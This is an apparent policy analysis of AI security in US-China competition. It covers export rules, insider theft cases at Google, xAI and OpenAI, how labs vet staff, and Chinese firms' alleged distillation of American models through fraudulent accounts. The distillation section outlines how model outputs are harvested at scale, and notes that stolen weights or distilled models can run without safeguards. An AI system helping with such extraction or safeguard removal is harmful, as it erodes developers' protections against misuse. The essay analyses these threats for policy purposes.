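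The labs' alarm made sense because many of their researchers come from abroad. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to a Georgetown estimate cited by Just Security. A deemed-export rule would cover a smaller share, since many of them have become citizens or hold green cards, and the companies don't publish how many it would cover. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

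### What the order did to the gap

Beijing slowed DeepSeek, one of China's leading labs, by pressing it to use Huawei chips. In June Washington went further and took the best publicly available American model off the market for over two weeks. This had little direct effect on the US lead over China, which averages seven months. Even if Anthropic had made no progress for 18 days, its lead would have shrunk by about 0.6 months, and OpenAI and Google kept working.

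A lasting rule of the same kind would affect the gap in two opposite ways. Keeping foreigners away from the models would make it harder for Chinese companies to train on their answers, which by IFP's rough estimate closes about 6.5 months of the gap. A rule on nationality would recover only part of this, because anyone in the United States could still pass answers on. Losing foreign staff would meanwhile slow the American labs, though nobody knows by how much. Suppose it slowed them by a fifth while Chinese labs kept their pace. The loss would be

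0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months of progress per year.

After three years the loss would come to 7.2 months, more than IFP's whole estimate. The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese labs that learn from American ones would slow down too. But the benefit of cutting off the answers is limited to what Chinese labs gain from them, while the loss from excluding researchers keeps growing. If security is the aim, a rule that limits only outside access therefore looks much better than one that also restricts staff, and the government arrived at something like that on June 26.

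Limiting access also has drawbacks. Foreign customers help pay for the next model, and Albergotti argued that building frontier models would become unprofitable if only Americans could use them. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their own models abroad. Shares in Zhipu jumped 33% after the order, according to Traders Union's *Anthropic block puts OpenAI, Google and Meta on alert*. Investors may have hoped that Zhipu would win Anthropic's customers, but the jump may also reflect Zhipu's release of its well-received GLM-5.2 the same month.

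The episode also reminded American allies how much they depend on Washington. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos in early July and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. A bank in Frankfurt that can't get the best American model for cyber defence has more reason to try an open-weight Chinese one, which no government can switch off once the bank has downloaded it.

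Smaller American labs may have become less competitive too. Anthropic could send senior engineers to Washington for daily talks, and OpenAI could negotiate a staged release. A company with 50 employees would struggle to do either.

### Rules since June

By August the administration had turned the voluntary scheme into a framework for cooperation before models are released. The White House doesn't plan to publish it, which smaller labs were unhappy about, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). A lab that can't read the rules has to guess whether they cover its next model. The framework also does nothing about Chinese competitors. It explicitly excludes open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and any limits on using Chinese models in America were still being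 negotiated separately.

In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips and servers. It does not cover AI models or the staff of AI labs. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as an interim final rule, and it took effect at once. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the department sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. A data centre that rents out thousands of chips has relatively few large customers and a contract with each, so it can check who they are far more easily than Anthropic could check the users of Fable 5.

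Senators were then considering related measures, including chip tracking and reviews of export licences, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If the Remote Access Security Act became law, it would give the department a much firmer basis for restricting foreign users of any model it had classified as controlled technology.

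The ordinary deemed-export rules still apply to foreign staff, and they are stricter for Chinese nationals than for many others. A lab may need a licence before a foreign employee works with controlled technology, which can include a model's output in tests of whether it could help someone build a chemical weapon. Exceptions let companies share some of this technology with nationals of partner countries, but Just Security says no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The lab has to apply separately for each person and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. Under the separate rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse such licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security proposes vetting people according to the sensitivity of their work, so that a Chinese engineer might be excluded from certain weapons tests but could still help train the model.

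## Theft by insiders, and how labs vet their staff

Labs vet their staff mainly to stop insiders from stealing secrets. In the clearest case so far, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026. In two other well-publicized cases, Elon Musk's xAI alleged that one of its engineers had revealed secrets to OpenAI, and prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia over a hidden recording device. As of late November 2026, no court finding of foreign government involvement stood in any of the three cases.

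### Linwei Ding

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a lawful permanent resident in 2021. He had access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. He avoided detection at first by copying them into Apple's Notes app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024).

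Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

Prosecutors alleged in an indictment that a Chinese technology company secretly paid Ding $14,800 a month from June 2022, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of its documents, which mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern swiped Ding's badge at Google to make it look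 as if he was in the office.

Google noticed the uploads in December 2023, seven months after the last one. A company investigator questioned Ding, who resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing. The FBI arrested him at his home in California in March 2024.

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, ruling that the evidence didn't show Ding had this knowledge or intent when he took the files.

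The timing of the evidence probably mattered. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he planned to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". He applied in late 2023, months after the uploads had ended. The application suggests that he came to want the Chinese government's support, but it is much weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2022.

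On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they don't restore the finding the judge overturned.

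### Xuechen Li

xAI sued a former employee before it sued OpenAI, according to Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The suit against OpenAI came to centre on Xuechen Li, formerly a senior engineer at xAI. The company alleged that Li gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him and discussed information connected to its Grok 4 model. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* describes xAI's theory of the motive, which was that OpenAI lagged in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training and wanted what Li knew about them.

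Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend it, then dismissed it for good on June 15. She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI trade secrets. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether Li took or revealed anything.

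The company that supposedly benefited was an American competitor, so the case has no evident link to a foreign state, but it is relevant to researchers who move to China. Lin wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that treating this as theft would expose them to liability every time they asked. By that reasoning, a Chinese lab that asks a former Google researcher what they worked on is also doing nothing unusual. The researcher still has a duty to keep specific secrets, but can legally take much of what makes an experienced person valuable to the new job.

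### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI used its own models to work out what the device was, identified the employee it believed responsible and called the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on October 9. The Justice Department also cites security footage in which he appeared to look behind the television, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

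Alfozan, 35, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said in a statement that it had no indication he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, Quinn reports in *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*.

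Investigators recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, and prosecutors say dozens of them captured OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors also say the recordings run throughout September, but they believe he installed the device in the conference room around September 28. If they are right about both, that device can't have made all the recordings. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that photos on his phone showed another recording device and televisions in other OpenAI rooms.

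In October the case looked like espionage. Prosecutors said an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and baby to fly out of the country the day after his arrest. Alfozan had searched an internal OpenAI tool for information on meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. But prosecutors acknowledged that he might have wanted to record the meetings for his own business. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that he was a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm.

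Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that by November prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. His lawyer quoted them somewhat more narrowly, as having found "no new evidence" for those theories. Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier refused bail, said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and agreed on November 24 to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond.

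At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This could fit what prosecutors had told the court if the material consists of things people said in the recorded meetings and nobody has found evidence that he passed it on. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. The investigation could still lead to further charges. For now, the contacts with Saudi officials establish only that he had an opportunity to help a foreign state.

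### What one employee could carry away

How much a theft narrows the gap depends on what the thief takes. An employee might steal a model's weights, a lab's training methods, or business documents such as product plans and contracts.

The weights are the largest of these, but they are still small enough to steal. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transmit it in about four and a half hours. The difficulty is getting access. A lab can keep the weights on machines that few people can reach, limit how much data those machines can send out, and require two people to approve any copy. With these controls, one employee probably couldn't take the weights without help or a serious mistake by the lab.

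If a thief got the weights to a Chinese company, that company would have a frontier model at once. If the stolen model was unreleased, it could even be better than any public model for a while. But the company would have only that one model. If its own research was seven months behind and it learned nothing from the stolen model, its own models would reach the same level about seven months later, and by then the American lab would have a newer one. The company would also need enough chips to run the model for many users.

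Stolen weights pose a danger that the months of lag don't measure, because whoever holds them can remove the safeguards or run the model without them. For a model like Mythos 5, that could help attackers immediately, even if the theft had little lasting effect on competition between labs.

Methods are much easier to take. A researcher can remember which training recipe worked and explain it to a new employer in an afternoon, and no limit on outgoing data can prevent that. There is no direct measurement of how much this shortens a lag, but IFP's estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth about 13 months allows a rough calculation. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each is worth

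13 / log₂(16) = 13 / 4 ≈ 3.3 months.

A stolen method that halves the computation needed to train a model would then cut the lag by about three months. One that makes training 20% more efficient would cut it by less than a month (3.3 × log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.9). Chinese labs may also have found the method already, or be about to, in which case stealing it would help less. A departing researcher who knows a dozen such methods could still shorten the lag considerably.

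Ding's files count as methods, though they covered hardware as well as software. Their value to a Chinese lab is hard to judge. Google's chip designs are of limited use to a company that can't get advanced chips manufactured, and Google's software runs partly on chips that Chinese labs don't have. Knowing how to keep thousands of chips working together would be more useful, since Chinese labs often have to use large numbers of weaker chips. Ding's convictions are for taking the files, whether or not anyone built anything with them.

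Business documents are easy to copy or photograph, but they would do the least to close the gap between models. Knowing OpenAI's prices for next year might help a competitor sell its products, but it wouldn't help it train a better model. Recordings of meetings are harder to classify because they could include both business and technical information. According to the Justice Department, executives used the bugged room to discuss technical research as well as strategy and partnerships.

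### Jacob Coxon's claim

Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. He has since warned that the pace of AI development threatens humanity. He told the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David on a podcast that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. When asked how sure he was, Coxon answered "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. NDTV's account contains no name, incident or document to support the figure.

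The claim isn't absurd, since Chinese intelligence has tried to get secrets from American companies' engineers before, as in the GE Aviation case. Anthropic told investors that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that state-backed actors might put pressure on its existing staff. This is better evidence than Coxon's, because a company has legal obligations about what it tells investors. But it is evidence only of attempts, and the quoted words don't mention China. The lack of public cases doesn't refute Coxon, because a lab might not know that a spy had infiltrated it.

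Coxon is a more useful witness on vetting, since he went through hiring at both companies. He says they do very little vetting, but Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Anthropic may have tightened its procedures since it hired him, and "strict" is a vague term.

Even if Coxon is right, his figure implies very little about any particular person. Take a company with 3,000 employees, and suppose each has the same small chance p of being a spy. The chance that the company has at least one is

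1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰,

which reaches 90% when p is about 1 in 1,300. Someone who fully accepts his claim about this company should therefore still think that any given employee is almost certainly innocent.

He also warns that such access would let Beijing steal a model whenever it wanted. That would require much more than having a spy employed at a lab. A spy in the sales department could copy customer lists, but would need someone else's help to reach the model's weights.

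### Why most alarms would be false

Any test for spies has a problem because spies are rare. Imagine a lab with 1,000 foreign employees, two of whom are spies. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and aren't an estimate for any real company. The lab has a screen that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which is probably better than any real screen could manage. On average, the results would be:

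| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| Total | 51.7 | 948.3 | 1,000 |

The screen flags about 52 people, of whom about two are spies, so a flagged employee has a 3.5% chance of being a spy (1.8 / 51.7). If the lab dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose about 50 innocent people, and there would still be a 19% chance that it had missed at least one spy.

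The flags still help, because a flagged employee has about a 1 in 29 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 500 for staff overall. The lab can then look closely at 52 people instead of 1,000. A second check of those 52 with the same accuracy would leave about four people under suspicion, of whom 1.6 would be spies on average. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If something innocent, such as frequent trips to see parents in Shanghai, triggers both checks, they will wrongly flag many of the same people and the second will add little.

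Screening by nationality is much less accurate than this imaginary test. A lab that treated all 1,000 foreign employees as suspects would be wrong about 998 of them. Singling out the Chinese employees would hardly help, because the China Initiative figures suggest that almost all of them would be innocent too.

Screening staff by nationality also misses some insiders. In 2019 prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of collecting information on critics of the Saudi government. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, was a US citizen, according to Fox 59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019). A jury convicted him in 2022. The other former employee, a Saudi citizen, had left the country before prosecutors charged him.

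The ban on foreign nationals that the US government briefly imposed on two Anthropic models wouldn't have covered the men in the recent criminal cases either, because it exempted permanent residents. Ding had become one in 2021, the year before he began uploading files, and Alfozan got his green card in 2020. Including green card holders would cover such cases, but it would also bar thousands of people who have settled in America and done nothing wrong.

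Ding's behaviour was a much better warning sign than his nationality. He moved hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over a year, took paid outside work and had somebody else use his badge. A lab can monitor all its employees for each of these. Google has said it has strict safeguards against such theft, but it took 19 months from his first upload to catch him. Monitoring behaviour produces false alarms, since people copy files for innocent reasons, but an unexplained upload is at least connected to the harm the lab wants to prevent.

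### Vetting people by what they can reach

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs adopt technology control plans. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used these for decades to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. A plan sets out who may see what, and how the organisation protects the technology, screens staff and trains them.

The amount of vetting would depend on how much damage someone could do:

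| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check of immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models; tests of dangerous capabilities | Review of foreign contacts, travel and business ties |
| Ability to move raw weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, adapted from security-clearance guidelines |

Khawam and Schnabel also want labs to record what employees ask internal models and how the models respond. In most industries, logging who opened a sensitive file is enough. But an unreleased model can produce sensitive information on request, so an employee may not need to open a file to get it.

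The middle level comes from a provision in the American rules on military technology. The provision allows certain transfers if the organisation screens its employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, and nationality alone is not enough reason to refuse access. Substantive contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing business ties, and continuing contact with their agents or citizens.

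A check like this might have raised questions about both criminal defendants, if the lab had found out about their outside interests. Ding visited Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that had offered him a senior post, and took part in meetings with investors without telling Google. Alfozan's venture capital firm lists him as a partner alongside a Saudi prince. The criterion of contact with citizens is more troublesome. Almost everyone who grew up in China has relatives and old classmates there, so a lab that applied it mechanically would end up screening by origin. Business ties and undisclosed payments are better grounds for suspicion than phone calls to relatives.

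Coxon wants to go further, with mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. He contrasts the labs with SpaceXAI, the former xAI, which is now part of Musk's space company and faces tighter restrictions as a defence contractor. Access to classified information, for example, generally requires US citizenship. Such rules would hurt AI labs much more than they hurt rocket companies, because more than a third of the NeurIPS authors working in America took their first degree in China, and although some are now citizens, many aren't.

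Privacy law also complicates vetting. Most of the leading labs are in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose what the investigation covers, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 already permits agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting. Congress could also override California's requirements for a few sensitive posts.

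Lyons has a point, because a real spy could learn a lot from reading the file. But secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes. Someone compiling a database could easily merge the records of the two researchers called Yao Shunyu, only one of whom works for a Chinese company. If the government sent a lab only a recommendation to refuse access, neither the lab nor the researcher would be likely to spot the error. A compromise would be to let an independent official with access to the file hear appeals.

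### What the labs already do

The labs have begun hiring people who used to do this work for the government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

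Labs also limit where employees can go. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it separates public meeting rooms from private ones. Meta's superintelligence lab occupies a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

The recording case raises doubts about these measures, because physical barriers do little against an employee who is allowed through them. OpenAI had hired its head of security more than a year earlier, and the conference room was restricted. Staff found the device within about two days, which is impressive. But if prosecutors are right about the recordings, someone had been taping meetings at the company for weeks before that.

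Unlike most AI researchers, former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people. But they may also bring habits from agencies where everyone is a citizen with a clearance and turning away a good candidate does relatively little harm. At a lab, a Chinese researcher who decides that the security team distrusts them can have an offer from a competitor within days.

### Does vetting drive people away?

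The objection that vetting drives away talent is serious. Government questions to a few hundred scientists in the late 2010s changed the behaviour of thousands who had done nothing wrong, and one researcher left Anthropic partly because of its public statements about China. Simon argues that excluding people by nationality reduces the inflow of talent and speeds up China's efforts to build its own capacity. A researcher who loses a job at a lab such as OpenAI after a false alarm also keeps everything they know about training models, so they can do more for a competitor than someone who never joined. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a grant applicant whom the government rejects on security grounds keeps the idea and has more reason to look for money elsewhere, possibly from a hostile government.

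The objection is strongest against vetting that covers everybody. In the earlier illustration, screening all 1,000 foreign employees wrongly flagged 50 people. The same screen applied only to 50 people who can move the weights, whatever their nationality, would wrongly flag two or three. A spy would be more likely to seek one of those jobs than one in marketing, and could do far more damage there. Applicants for such sensitive jobs also tend to expect intrusive questions.

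A lab's response to a flag matters as much as how many flags it raises. Moving someone off a project for two weeks while an investigator checks a business connection is unpleasant but tolerable. But if a flag usually ends a career, people will hide harmless contacts, which makes later checks less accurate, and some will leave before anyone questions them.

Nobody has published evidence on how vetting affects recruitment at AI labs, so it is uncertain how much strict checks would hurt hiring. They still look worthwhile for the few people who can access the weights, since a single theft could temporarily erase the American lead. The case for intensive checks on everyone else is much weaker. Researchers know the methods they work with, and vetting can't stop an honest employee from taking that knowledge to a better job, so a lab protects it mainly by giving people reasons to stay.

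## Copying models through their outputs

A Chinese company can learn from an American model without hiring anyone, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method, called distillation, limits what control over researchers can achieve. Even if the United States kept all its researchers and caught every thief, Chinese companies could keep learning this way as long as they could get answers from American models.

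### What a model's answers teach

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining gives it basic abilities by having it predict trillions of tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Post-training then improves how it handles particular tasks, and distillation mostly helps at this stage. A developer collects problems, has a stronger "teacher" model solve them, and trains a weaker "student" model to predict the solutions. For a question x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the sum

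−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer itself. With enough examples the student picks up the teacher's habits, such as splitting a problem into steps and checking the result.

Researchers can try training one model on another's outputs with relatively few examples. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a report that Khaleej Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of those papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that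 the method is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

A teacher model can also grade answers, which provides the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria.

But the answers don't contain the model's weights, its internal design or the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for computing power. A student model with weak pretraining may copy the layout of a proof without being able to tell whether the proof is right. It also learns little about subjects the questions don't cover. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, so a student could learn to find software flaws without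 learning to refuse to help attackers.

### Why permitted and forbidden uses look alike

Helen Toner of Georgetown told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation is "not inherently nefarious". She said that Google makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil companies' models for research (Toner, 2026).

The difference is mainly permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract. Reuters notes that distillation itself isn't illegal, though American officials argue that doing it covertly and on a large scale can amount to intellectual property theft.

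A provider can't tell from a single request who will use the answer or why. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business customer might send. The company becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from accounts that seem to act together. A large customer testing its own product might look similar, so any filter will catch some honest users.

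### The accusations

Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic made similar accusations against seven Chinese companies in a September report, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarizes.

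| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | named again |

The roughly 80-fold rise in DeepSeek's figure doesn't show how much more training data it collected, because the two counts cover different periods and Anthropic had probably become better at detection. Some of the exchanges in September's count also began with the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed about 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. If so, Moonshot was using Claude to serve its customers, though it could also have kept the answers for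 training.

Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's records. The company also has a stake in the argument. It supports chip export controls, and it says distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof the controls have failed. Its specific figures still deserve some weight, because it says other companies observed some of the same activity.

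The US government made similar accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. On September 8 the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published a joint advisory on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

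In an intelligence advisory, US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that being aware of the extraction doesn't mean the government directed it.

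The advisory contains some errors, or at least unexplained details. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Later versions of V3 could explain this, though the agencies don't mention any. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI itself had published. These problems suggest that the agencies compiled the lists without much care, but they don't make the main accusation false.

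The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. They have a point if they mean what American companies spent on building the teachers. DeepSeek's own bill for the answers would have been tiny. Suppose each of the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February count produced 2,000 tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the price for Fable in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the cost would be

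150,000 × 2,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $15,000.

Anthropic counted only the exchanges with Claude that it detected, but even a hundred times as many would cost $1.5 million.

### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry also rejected what it called "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. In July, after the accusation about Kimi K3, another foreign ministry spokesman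 had attributed China's progress in AI to "greater self-reliance", according to Gokce (2026) in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the charge is that these companies did it covertly and against the terms of service. The comparison with American companies is also imperfect, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for others to build on, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access under terms that forbid using it to train competing models. State-run Global Times makes a better objection, that the advisory contains no evidence. The agencies published lists of models and skills, but nothing that would let a reader verify them.

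None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, The Business Times reports.

Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. An American official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Beijing encourages distillation in general as a way to put small, cheap models into factories, but Reuters found no written government instruction for companies to distil American models.

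### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributes much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

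The dates make it unlikely that Fable's answers account for most of K3's abilities. Because of the June shutdown, the public had access to Fable for less than three weeks before Moonshot launched K3 on July 16. By then Moonshot had almost certainly finished pretraining K3, so Fable's answers could have improved only the last stages of its training. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer, and Anthropic's count for the company starts in May.

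Published Chinese research, such as DeepSeek's work on more efficient attention, is evidence of original methods. Nobody could have copied that design from Claude's answers, which don't reveal how Claude works inside. Outsiders can also check some of Moonshot's claims about K3's architecture because the model's weights are public, but they can't tell from the weights which data Moonshot trained it on. However, Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude to help with research on model architecture and to develop its training infrastructure, which would be assistance from an American model but not distillation.

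IFP's estimate of about 6.5 months is the only attempt to put a number on the effect. It starts from America's advantage in computing power, so it depends on how well Chinese labs use their own computing power. If their work on efficiency lets them do more with each chip than American labs do, their own engineering accounts for some of the 6.5 months. If they do less with each chip, distillation or another kind of spillover must be helping them more than IFP estimates.

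A better test has begun, because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Reuters' sources say the safeguards have slowed Moonshot and Z.ai. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the safeguards to have an effect sooner than the new limits on overseas computing power will, because distillation helps with the post-training of intermediate releases. He expects the limits on computing power to have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Because the two measures now overlap, their effects will be hard to tell apart.

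Distillation has probably shortened the gap by some months, mostly by improving coding, reasoning and agentic work. It is a much less convincing explanation for how Chinese companies could build strong models in the first place. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A lab that mainly copies other models will also find it hard to overtake them.

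### Releasing a model or withholding it

When a company sells its best model to the public, competitors can start copying it from the first day, and the company can't stop them by charging more. On the same assumptions as before, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million, less than a tenth of a percent of the roughly $18 billion a year it plans to invest in AI.

A company can delay copying by keeping a new model in-house, but this costs it a lot of revenue. Suppose a model would sell well for six months before a better one replaced it. Holding it back for the first three months delays copying by three months, but also halves its time on the market. The lost revenue would have helped pay for the next model, and customers who can't wait may go to a competitor, possibly a Chinese one.

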